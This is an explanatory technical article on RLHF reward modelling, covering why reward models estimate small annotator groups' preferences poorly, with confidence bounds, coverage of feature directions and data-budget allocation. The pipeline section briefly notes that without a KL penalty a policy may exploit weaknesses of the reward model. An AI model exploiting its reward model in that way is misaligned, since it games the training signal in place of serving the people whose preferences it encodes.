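# Why Reward Models Learn Small Groups' Preferences Less Accurately

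## How a group's comparisons become a reward estimate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators, often paid contractors, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. The scores replace the annotators' judgements during this last stage, so errors in the scores become errors in what the language model learns. Annotators have different preferences, and some groups supply far fewer judgements than others, so the reward model has less evidence about what those smaller groups prefer.

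### The training pipeline

The method began outside language. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dropped the reward signal that an environment normally supplies and used a person's preferences between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Researchers first applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. For language models the pattern comes largely from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. This is the reference policy; a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given the prompt. Three steps follow. (Many accounts count the imitation stage as step one and merge the first two steps below.)

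The developer first collects comparisons, each of which is one annotator's judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI's researchers found the comparisons within a ranking so correlated that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. The theory in the following sections treats comparisons as independent, so for data of this kind the number of comparisons overstates the evidence.

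Next the developer fits the reward model r(x, y), which gives response y to prompt x a score.

In the last step the language model trains against that score. The policy π should earn a high expected reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that without the penalty the policy may drift away from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. They also give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability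 by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With a small β, modest errors in the reward therefore cause large changes in what the model writes.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It relies on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

### From judgements to a fitted reward

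That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here, σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the better response is chosen. Under this model, annotators can contradict themselves and each other, most often when two responses are almost equally good.

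Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine a reward's absolute level. OpenAI's team therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

To say anything exact about estimation error one needs a form for r. Most of the theory takes the reward to be linear in fixed features:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

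Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response, and the parameter θ is a list of d weights. In a language model, the features are usually the activations just before the network's last layer. They have no names like "brevity", and there are many of them. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Most later work on this question builds on the analysis in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), where φ is fixed and only θ is learned. Zhu and colleagues call this a simplification, since InstructGPT's training also adjusted the features.

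With a linear reward, the reward difference between two responses is θ multiplied by their feature difference, the features of one response minus those of the other. Write Δφ<sub>i</sub> for the features of the winner minus the features of the loser in comparison i. Maximum likelihood estimation then picks the weights under which the judgements that annotators actually gave are most probable:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi_i\big)$$

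This is logistic regression on feature differences, a very old and well-understood procedure. How a single comparison acts on the estimate is visible in the slope of its term in the sum, which is

$$\big(1-\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi_i)\big)\,\Delta\phi_i .$$

Each comparison moves the weights θ only along the difference between the two responses' features, and moves them further when the current weights gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. If two responses are equally brief, the choice between them does not change the weight on brevity, however much the annotator cares about it.

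Two problems can arise with small datasets. When every judgement on some feature goes the same way, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on that feature grows, so no finite weight is best. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by searching only among parameter vectors of length at most B. The second problem is that when no comparison separates two values of θ, both fit equally well. Their procedure then takes any of the best-fitting values.

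### Groups of annotators

Annotators do not all share one reward function, although everything so far assumes they do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another considers too verbose. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits the annotators into groups with different preference distributions, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies the same idea to the linear setting. Each group u has its own true parameter θ<sub>u</sub>, and its members choose by the Bradley–Terry model with that parameter. The group supplies N<sub>u</sub> comparisons, and N is the total over all groups. Fitting the formula above to the group's comparisons alone gives its estimate, θ̂<sub>u</sub>. Many pipelines instead fit one pooled reward model to everyone's comparisons, which introduces a different kind of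 error.

N<sub>u</sub> is the number of comparisons, not annotators. The formulas treat a hundred comparisons from two annotators the same as a hundred comparisons from a hundred annotators, because they assume that everyone in the group has the same θ<sub>u</sub>. The estimate relies heavily on that assumption when there are only two annotators.

The set-up also assumes that whoever fits the model knows each annotator's group, which is sometimes realistic. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked ratings from 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to detailed profiles of them. *PAFO* (2026), a method for training reward models that serve groups more evenly, also relies on group labels during training. Where labels are missing, Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the judgements with the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates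 between estimating who belongs to each group and refitting each group's reward. Mistakes in these estimates of membership add errors that the following analysis leaves out. Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figure for the volume of human preference data behind Google's Gemini models, and only a broad statement about the diversity of the people who produced some of the data.

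Annotators differ in what they want and in how consistently they choose. Liu and colleagues describe models that account for consistency by multiplying the reward difference by a reliability factor for each annotator. In a linear model, doubling a group's reliability has the same effect on its choices as doubling all the weights in θ<sub>u</sub>, so the comparisons cannot show whether a group is careless or has mild preferences. The direction of θ<sub>u</sub>, meaning the ratios between its weights, represents what the group values, and its length depends on both how strong those preferences are and how consistently the group chooses.

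### What "minority" means

Writers on this subject use the word for at least three different things.

A "small group" can mean one with a small share of the population, but a group's share of the data may differ from its share of the population. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, surveyed its annotators and found that they were more likely to be White and American. PRISM set out to widen participation, yet Kirk and colleagues report that their sample still skews White, Western and educated. It also contains only English speakers, which excludes most of the world's population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes employees of the developer. Recruitment can also overrepresent less populous regions. Outside Britain and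 the United States, PRISM's quotas gave each world region a similar number of places, whatever its population.

"Minority group" can mean a group with few comparisons in the data. *PAFO* uses the term this way when it describes users with low support. Because the estimation error depends on the number of comparisons, from here on the term has this meaning, whatever the group's share of the population.

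"Minority" can also mean the group that gets the lowest expected reward from the trained policy. Chakraborty and colleagues' method looks for a policy that maximizes this lowest reward. Mukherjee and colleagues call this worst-off group the "reward minority", to distinguish it from the "statistical minority". A group with few comparisons is not worst off if its tastes happen to match everyone else's, and a large group can still be badly served. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models on two broad dimensions of values. The models' English responses aligned with only 41% of people's preference scores, so they did not match the preferences of most respondents.

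### An example with two features

The calculations below use an invented example. A developer has N = 10,000 comparisons, of which N<sub>u</sub> = 100 come from the minority group. Each response has two features, brevity and positive sentiment. The minority group's true weights are 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on sentiment, taken from a film-review experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues scored responses for a simulated minority by 70% sentiment and 30% conciseness. Their simulated annotators always chose the response with the higher score, but annotators in this example choose with Bradley–Terry noise, as the theory assumes.

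The group's 100 comparisons are very unevenly spread over the two features:

| The two responses differ by one unit in | Feature difference (brevity, sentiment) | Comparisons | True weight | Chance that the annotator picks the response with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity only | (1, 0) | 95 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Sentiment only | (0, 1) | 5 | 0.7 | 67% |

So the group cares more than twice as much about sentiment as about brevity, but nearly all of its comparisons concern brevity. The exact split is made up, but lopsided data like this arise easily because annotators can only judge the responses a model offers them. Zhang and colleagues describe users choosing between replies to a prompt about grief. Some would prefer comfort that affirms their faith, and others a secular reply. If the model hardly ever writes the religious version, no number of judgements will show who wanted it. On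 the everyday prompts they tested, 60 to 80% of four-response sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

The judgements in the example are also noisier than real ones tend to be. Two members of the group who judged the same sentiment pair would agree only about 56% of the time, whereas InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time. Annotators with firmer preferences would give more informative answers, so the example is a better guide to where the error falls than to how large it is in practice.

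A policy has to trade brevity against positivity. Suppose one response is a unit briefer and another is a unit more positive. The positive response is better by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under the true weights, and a member of the group would choose it about 60% of the time. None of the group's 100 comparisons offers that choice, so the reward model's prediction depends on the two fitted weights, one estimated from 95 judgements and the other from five.

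We still need to know how far the fitted weights can lie from 0.3 and 0.7, whether the error falls mainly on brevity or on sentiment, and how much reward the group loses when a policy trains on the result. Statisticians answer the first question with a confidence bound, a limit on the estimation error that holds with a stated probability. The formula for this bound includes N<sub>u</sub>.

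## How the confidence bound depends on the number of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues proved a confidence bound for maximum likelihood estimation from comparisons, and Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to one group at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N_u}+\lambda B^2}$$

The left side measures how far the group's estimated weights are from its true weights. The right side is an upper limit on that distance, and it shrinks as the group supplies more comparisons.

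### What the symbols mean

The matrix Σ<sub>u</sub> is the comparison covariance, the average outer product of the group's feature differences. It determines how the bound measures error. Write e for the error vector θ̂<sub>u</sub> − θ<sub>u</sub>. Then

$$\|e\|_{\Sigma_u}^2=e^{\top}\Sigma_u e=\frac1{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(e^{\top}\Delta\phi_i\big)^2$$

Each term in the sum is the squared error in the predicted reward difference for one comparison. The norm is therefore the root-mean-square error over the pairs that the group judged. Errors on other kinds of pairs may be much larger.

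The number of features is d, and each one adds a weight to estimate from the same data. The chance that the bound fails is δ, which has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, while d is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in the survey by Liu and colleagues. B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

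γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}$$

Here L is the greatest length of a feature difference. (Zhu and colleagues define L as the greatest length of a single feature vector. Two such vectors can differ by 2L, so their proof has 2LB in the exponents, although their statement of the result has LB.)

Finally, λ is a small number added in every direction so that the mathematics still works where the group made no comparisons. If λ is fixed and positive, the term λB² does not shrink as N<sub>u</sub> grows, so the bound never reaches zero, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by letting λ be zero when the comparisons test every direction. Otherwise, they set λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²N<sub>u</sub>),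 which makes the two terms under the root equal, so both shrink as N<sub>u</sub> grows.

### Deriving the bound

The estimate θ̂<sub>u</sub> minimizes ℓ(θ), the negative log-likelihood of the group's judgements, averaged over its comparisons. The proof shows that ℓ rises steeply enough around the true weights for its minimum to lie close to them.

The first step concerns curvature. For a comparison with reward difference t, the second derivative of the loss is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). This is 1/4 when the two responses are equally good and falls towards zero as one becomes much better. Since reward differences are bounded, it never falls below γ, and so

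$$\ell(\theta_u+e)\;\ge\;\ell(\theta_u)+\nabla\ell(\theta_u)^{\top}e+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|e\|_{\Sigma_u}^2$$

The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true weights do, so ℓ(θ<sub>u</sub> + e) ≤ ℓ(θ<sub>u</sub>). Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|e\|_{\Sigma_u}^2\;\le\;-\nabla\ell(\theta_u)^{\top}e$$

The gradient on the right is the noise term. Put the two responses of comparison i in a fixed order, and let x<sub>i</sub> be the features of the first minus those of the second. Let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and p<sub>i</sub> the true probability of that choice. Then

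$$-\nabla\ell(\theta_u)=\frac1{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i$$

Each y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> is zero on average, so only chance makes the gradient differ from zero.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the noise from the error:

$$-\nabla\ell(\theta_u)^{\top}e\;\le\;\|\nabla\ell(\theta_u)\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\|e\|_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}$$

The remaining step is to bound the size of the noise. If the comparisons are independent, the products of different comparisons' noise average to zero, so only the squares contribute to the expected squared noise. A choice between two responses has a variance of at most 1/4, so each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4N<sub>u</sub>), for a total of at most d/(4N<sub>u</sub>). A concentration inequality, which limits how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its average, turns this into a bound that holds with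 probability 1 − δ and adds the log(1/δ) term.

When λ = 0, dividing both sides by ‖e‖ shows that the error is at most 2/γ times the noise, which is the first term of the bound. A positive λ adds λ‖e‖² to the error. The true and estimated weights both have length at most B, so this addition is at most 4λB², which produces the second term.

### What the square root implies

The bound falls as one over the square root of N<sub>u</sub>, so a group must supply four times as many comparisons to halve it. In the example, the minority has 100 comparisons and everyone else has 9,900. If both sets are equally well spread over the features, the minority's bound is about 10 times wider (√99).

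Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, but Chen and colleagues give a version with explicit constants for data that test every direction. With λ = 0 it becomes

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}\le\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

In the example, d is 2, every feature difference has length 1, and we assume the weight vector has length at most 1. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1.96 for the minority and 0.20 for the 9,900 other comparisons. Any two weight vectors of length at most 1 lie within 1.95 of each other in the minority's norm, so the bound from its 100 comparisons guarantees nothing beyond what the assumption on length does.

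The bound depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, not on its share of the data. A minority that supplies 1% of the comparisons has a bound of 1.96 when the total is 10,000 and 0.20 when the total is a million. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes every group's estimate more accurate, but the minority's bound stays 10 times the majority's. The same number of extra comparisons helps a small group more than a large one. Starting from a total of 10,000, another thousand from the minority would cut its bound by 70%, while another thousand from the majority would cut the majority's bound by only 5%.

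The bound becomes almost useless when N<sub>u</sub> is smaller than d, because the first term under the root is then larger than 1/γ². If LB = 1 and C = 1, the bound exceeds 5, but the limits on features and weights already keep the error in any reward difference below 2. For example, a reward model with 4,096 features has 4,096 weights, and 100 comparisons can constrain at most 100 combinations of them. Even 10,000 comparisons amount to about 2.4 per feature.

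But this is a worst case, because the proof counts all d directions as if the features varied equally in them. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If most of the variation in a group's comparisons falls in 20 directions, the noise term is closer to what it would be if d were 20, and a few hundred comparisons can be informative.

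### Why the bound is not an error bar

The factor γ makes the bound far too wide to report as a margin of error. γ is about 0.2 when LB = 1 and under 0.007 when LB = 5. The bound contains 1/γ, so this increase in the reward range makes it 30 times wider, and a group would need almost 900 times as many comparisons to compensate. If LB is replaced by 2LB, as in Zhu and colleagues' proof, γ is 0.105 when LB = 1 and 0.000045 when LB = 5.

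A comparison is less informative when one response is much better than the other. When one response is better by 5, annotators choose it 99.3% of the time, and when it is better by 6, they choose it 99.8% of the time. Telling those two rates apart takes a lot of data. But the proof treats every comparison as if it were that uninformative, even if most pairs are close in quality.

Statisticians usually compute error bars from the Fisher information, which uses the actual probability of each choice. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the information from one comparison as

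$$\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top},\qquad t=\theta_u^{\top}\Delta\phi$$

Adding this up over the group's comparisons and inverting the total gives the approximate covariance of the estimated weights. Suppose all 100 of the minority's comparisons tested brevity, whose true weight is 0.3. The 95% interval would be the estimate plus or minus 0.40, so the data could easily fail to show whether the group likes brevity. With 9,900 comparisons, it would be plus or minus 0.04. These intervals also shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, but they are much narrower than the bound. For the example's actual mix of comparisons, the same approximation gives a 95% bound of about 0.52 on the minority's error, compared with 1.96 from the formula above.

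The approximation is reliable only for large samples, which is a problem for the small groups that need it most. The minority made five comparisons about sentiment, and there is a 14% chance that all five go the same way. In that case, the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate of the sentiment weight is infinite and the usual interval does not exist.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) extends these intervals to annotators who differ in reliability. It models each annotator's consistency as a function of characteristics such as age or education. Its algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and updating this function. Developers can use the resulting intervals to test whether estimation noise could explain the difference in reward between two answers.

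The theory requires independent samples and a number of features that stays fixed as the data grow. It also assumes one reward function for everyone, so annotators can differ in how reliably they choose but not in what they value. A developer could fit the model to one group separately, but a hundred comparisons with thousands of features would be far from meeting the theory's conditions.

### Could a better estimator need fewer comparisons?

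Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how to estimate the quality scores of d items from annotators' pairwise comparisons. They proved that for any estimation method, some scores lead to an expected squared error of at least a constant times d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Maximum likelihood achieves the same rate, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their proof builds a large set of score vectors that are far apart but lead to very similar choices, so n comparisons are not enough to reliably identify the true one.

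A group with a brevity weight of 0.3 would choose the briefer response in about 57 of 100 comparisons, while a group indifferent to brevity would choose it in about 50. Chance typically moves either count by five, so both groups are quite likely to produce results such as 53 or 54, and no analysis of the count can determine which group produced it.

The theorem covers item scores, though Zhu and colleagues state that a similar argument works for general linear features. It requires a large enough sample and a chain of comparisons connecting every pair of items. The scores must also lie within a known range, because otherwise the worst-case error is unlimited. The constants in the upper and lower bounds depend differently on this range, so the theorem supports the dependence on d and n but does not show that the severe penalty from γ is unavoidable.

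Shah and colleagues also compared pairwise choices with numerical ratings. The error falls at the same square-root rate with both, and only the constants differ, even though a rating seems to contain more information. Asking a small group for ratings instead of choices may therefore reduce the error somewhat, depending on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

Improving on this bound requires information from outside the group's own comparisons. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues assume that groups share underlying traits, and use this assumption to claim a bound that depends on N instead of N<sub>u</sub>.

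### Several comparisons from the same annotator

A small group's data often come from a few people who each judge many pairs, which violates the proof's assumption of independence.

Members of a group never have exactly the same preferences. If one annotator likes brevity more than the group does on average, all of that person's comparisons about brevity lean the same way. Averaging over more of them does not remove the lean. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. For m comparisons per person with a correlation of ρ between them, it is

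$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 25 annotators each make 20 comparisons and the within-person correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so their 500 comparisons contain as much information as about 172 independent ones, and the error is 1.7 times as large as the formula gives. If the same 25 people each make 40 comparisons, the equivalent number rises only to 204, whereas recruiting 25 more people to make 20 each raises it to 345. The equivalent number for the original 25 can't exceed 25/0.1 = 250, however many comparisons they make.

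The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value will vary with the task and with how similar the group's members are. If the aim was to estimate the preferences of the wider population that InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors came from, the same arithmetic would limit their comparisons to the equivalent of 400 independent ones. Public voting sites instead collect a few votes from each of many users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of LM Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. At fewer than three votes per user, the design effect would be only about 1.2.

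Rankings cause a similar problem. When a developer splits them into pairs, Zhu and colleagues' bound still counts each ranking only once.

Aiyer and Shao explain why asking as many people as possible for one comparison each can fail when the goal is the average reward over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a group prefer response A by 2 and the other 40% prefer response B by 4. B has the higher average reward, by 0.4, but A would win about 54% of single comparisons because the logistic function compresses large differences. Adding more annotators would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

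Repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task show how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only slowly, with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models being ranked. One of their algorithms needs only a constant number on average. A developer who wants to know a varied group's average reward should therefore recruit many members and ask each a few repeated questions.

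### Dividing a fixed budget among groups

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons, and the minority group is 1% of the population. How the bound suggests dividing them between the groups depends on what the developer wants to minimize. The calculation below assumes that both groups have the same features, reward range and coverage, and that comparisons are independent and cost the same. Error is then proportional to 1/√N<sub>u</sub>. The table sets the error from 10,000 comparisons to 1.

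| Rule | Minority comparisons | Majority comparisons | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion to population | 100 | 9,900 | 10.0 | 1.01 |
| Minimize the population-weighted average error | 446 | 9,554 | 4.7 | 1.02 |
| Minimize the population-weighted squared error | 913 | 9,087 | 3.3 | 1.05 |
| Equalize the bounds | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.41 |

Let s<sub>u</sub> be a group's share of the population. The second rule minimizes the sum of s<sub>u</sub>/√N<sub>u</sub>. This sum is smallest when moving a comparison from either group to the other would not reduce it, which happens when N<sub>u</sub> is proportional to s<sub>u</sub><sup>2/3</sup>. The third rule minimizes the sum of s<sub>u</sub>/N<sub>u</sub>, which makes N<sub>u</sub> proportional to the square root of s<sub>u</sub>.

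Proportional sampling gives everyone the same chance of being asked, which is fair if fairness depends only on who takes part. But it makes the minority's estimate ten times less accurate than the majority's. This is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, even for someone who cares only about the population average, because moving 346 comparisons to the minority more than halves its error and raises the majority's by less than 2%.

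Minimizing the average error weights everyone's error equally. The minority receives more than its proportional share of comparisons only because the first few hundred reduce its error so much. A small improvement for each of 99 people in the majority can still outweigh a large improvement for one person in the minority.

With squared errors, each person still counts equally, but an error twice as large counts as four times as bad. That gives some priority to people whose preferences the model estimates very poorly. The choice between this rule and the previous one is partly empirical, because it depends on how quickly harm grows as the reward estimate gets worse.

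Equalizing the bounds treats groups, rather than individuals, as the units that deserve equal accuracy. The developer asks for 99 times as many comparisons per minority member as per majority member, and the majority's error rises by 41% compared with proportional sampling. The allocation also depends heavily on how groups are defined, since splitting the majority into two groups would give it two thirds of the budget.

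The number of available annotators can change the choice. Suppose the developer can find only 50 members of the minority, and the within-person correlation is still 0.1. The 913 comparisons under the squared-error rule would be equivalent to about 335 independent ones, and the 5,000 needed to equalize the bounds would be equivalent to about 459. Moving more than 4,000 comparisons from the majority to the minority would therefore add the equivalent of about 124 independent comparisons, and the two groups' errors would still be unequal unless the majority also had only 50 annotators. Recruiting more members of the minority would improve the minority's estimate more than asking the same 50 people for more judgements.

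## Which directions of the feature space stay poorly covered

Dividing a budget by the number of comparisons assumes that all comparisons are equally informative. In the running example, 95 of the minority's 100 comparisons test brevity and only five test sentiment. The confidence bound limits the average error over pairs like those the group judged, so it mostly limits the error on brevity. An error of 1 in the estimated sentiment weight alone measures only 0.22 in the norm of Σ<sub>u</sub>, compared with 0.97 for the same error in the brevity weight alone.

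### The confidence set as an ellipsoid

Write ε for the right-hand side of the bound. The weight vectors that satisfy the bound form a confidence set around the estimate:

$$\big\{\theta:\;(\theta-\hat\theta_u)^{\top}(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta_u)\le\varepsilon^2\big\}$$

With two features this set is an ellipse, and with more it is an ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues also exclude any vector longer than B. The axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ<sub>u</sub>, and each eigenvalue μ is the average squared feature difference along its eigenvector. The half-length of that axis is

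$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}}$$

The ellipsoid is therefore short in directions that the comparisons covered often and long in directions they covered rarely. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.95 for brevity and 0.05 for sentiment. With λ = 0 and the approximate 95% bound of 0.52 from the previous section, the half-lengths are 0.53 for brevity and 2.3 for sentiment.

A direction that no comparison tested lies in the null space of Σ<sub>u</sub>, so its eigenvalue is zero. If λ is also zero, the ellipsoid is unbounded in that direction, and only the limit B on the weight vector's length constrains the estimate.

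For a small group, most directions stay poorly covered. Each comparison adds a rank-one outer product to Σ<sub>u</sub>, so the rank of Σ<sub>u</sub> is at most the number of comparisons, N<sub>u</sub>. With 4,096 features and 100 comparisons, the null space has at least 3,996 dimensions, and it has more if some comparisons add no new direction. For example, a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but covers at most eight directions, because all 36 differences can be computed from the eight differences between one response and the others. Three such rankings would supply 108 comparisons but cover at most 24 directions. Mukherjee and colleagues note that when N<sub>u</sub> is small, the bound controls the error only in the few directions that Σ<sub>u</sub> covers.

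### The error on a particular pair

Let v be the feature difference between two responses. The error in their predicted reward difference is v<sup>⊤</sup>(θ̂<sub>u</sub> − θ<sub>u</sub>), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|v^{\top}(\hat\theta_u-\theta_u)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|v\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}},\qquad \|v\|_{(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^{\top}(\Sigma_u+\lambda I)^{-1}v}$$

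The number of comparisons determines ε, and coverage determines the norm of v, which we call the coverage norm. This norm is large when v points along a long axis of the ellipsoid.

Standard errors split in the same way. When annotators are nearly indifferent, each choice has a variance of about 1/4, so the standard error of the predicted difference is the coverage norm times 2/√N<sub>u</sub>. The table uses λ = 0 and compares the minority's data with 9,900 comparisons in the same proportions.

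| Predicted difference | v (brevity, sentiment) | True value | Coverage norm | Standard error, 100 comparisons | Standard error, 9,900 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit briefer | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| One unit more positive | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| More positive response against briefer one | (−1, 1) | 0.4 | 4.59 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

With 100 comparisons, the estimated sentiment weight has the wrong sign about 22% of the time, compared with 7% for brevity. When the sentiment weight has the wrong sign, the reward model scores responses as if the group disliked the trait it cares about most. The same uneven coverage does much less harm to a large group. With 9,900 comparisons, the sentiment estimate is still more than four times as uncertain as the brevity estimate, but the weight of 0.7 is almost eight standard errors from zero, so a wrong sign is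 extremely unlikely.

The normal approximation is crude with five comparisons. Only six results are possible, and they give unrestricted estimates of ±0.41, ±1.39 and ±∞, none of which is close to 0.7. The estimate has the wrong sign when at most two of the five judgements favour the more positive response. The exact probability of this is 21%, so the approximation works for the sign even though it describes the possible estimates badly.

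### Untested directions that do no harm

An untested direction matters only if a choice between responses depends on it. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), so the comparison covariance is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The comparisons provide no information about the first weight, so the coverage norm of the first response's features grows without limit as λ approaches zero. But the coverage norm of the difference between the two responses' features never exceeds 1. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect which response is better.

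This is why coverage calculations should use feature differences, or subtract a common reference vector from every response's features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. But the untested weight starts to matter if the model later writes a response with features (0, 0), because that weight affects the choice between the new response and either of the others.

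In the simplest version of the theory, responses share no features and each has its own reward. Σ<sub>u</sub> then describes a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are lines between them. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine every reward difference and leave only the absolute level open. Suppose instead that a group compared two secular replies only with each other and two religious replies only with each other. Adding ten to both religious rewards would not change the probability of any of these judgements, so even thousands more comparisons within each pair would not show how the religious rewards compare with the secular ones. A single comparison between a secular and a religious reply would provide some evidence about that difference.

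Comparing two responses indirectly, through other responses, gives a less accurate estimate of their difference than comparing them directly. If a chain of three links connects two responses, and each link has n comparisons between nearly equal responses, the estimated difference has three times the variance it would have from n direct comparisons.

Replies to different prompts are normally unconnected in this graph, which is harmless because a policy never has to choose between them. When replies to two prompts share features, a judgement on one prompt can inform predictions on the other, but only if the group values those features the same way on both.

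### Too few comparisons and missing contrasts

A group can have poor coverage simply because it has made few comparisons, and only a handful of them were between responses that differ in the way the group cares about. Collecting more data of the same kind solves this problem unless the responses hardly ever differ in that way.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' set-up, the reference model writes both responses. Suppose each response independently has some trait with probability p. Two responses then differ in the trait with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 1%, about 2% of pairs differ. A group with 100 comparisons would have about two such pairs on average, and a 14% chance of having none. A group with 10,000 comparisons would have about 198.

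More comparisons reduce ε, but the expected proportion of useful pairs stays at 2%, so the coverage norm stays at about 7.1. If the trait appeared in half of all responses, the norm would be 1.4. Estimating this preference as accurately as from balanced responses therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons from the group. If p is zero, the preference can't be estimated from these comparisons, however many the group provides.

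Most of the four-response sets that Zhang and colleagues sampled lacked any response expressing traditional values, and most lacked any expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses to prompts in Hindi than in English, so two groups with the same values could see different contrasts because they write in different languages.

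Zhang and colleagues then tested whether different candidate responses would help. They kept the prompts from the PRISM dataset and got responses in three ways: sampling repeatedly from one model, using PRISM's original responses from 21 models, or asking one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. They call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. On the everyday prompts from their survey, this method raised the average share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

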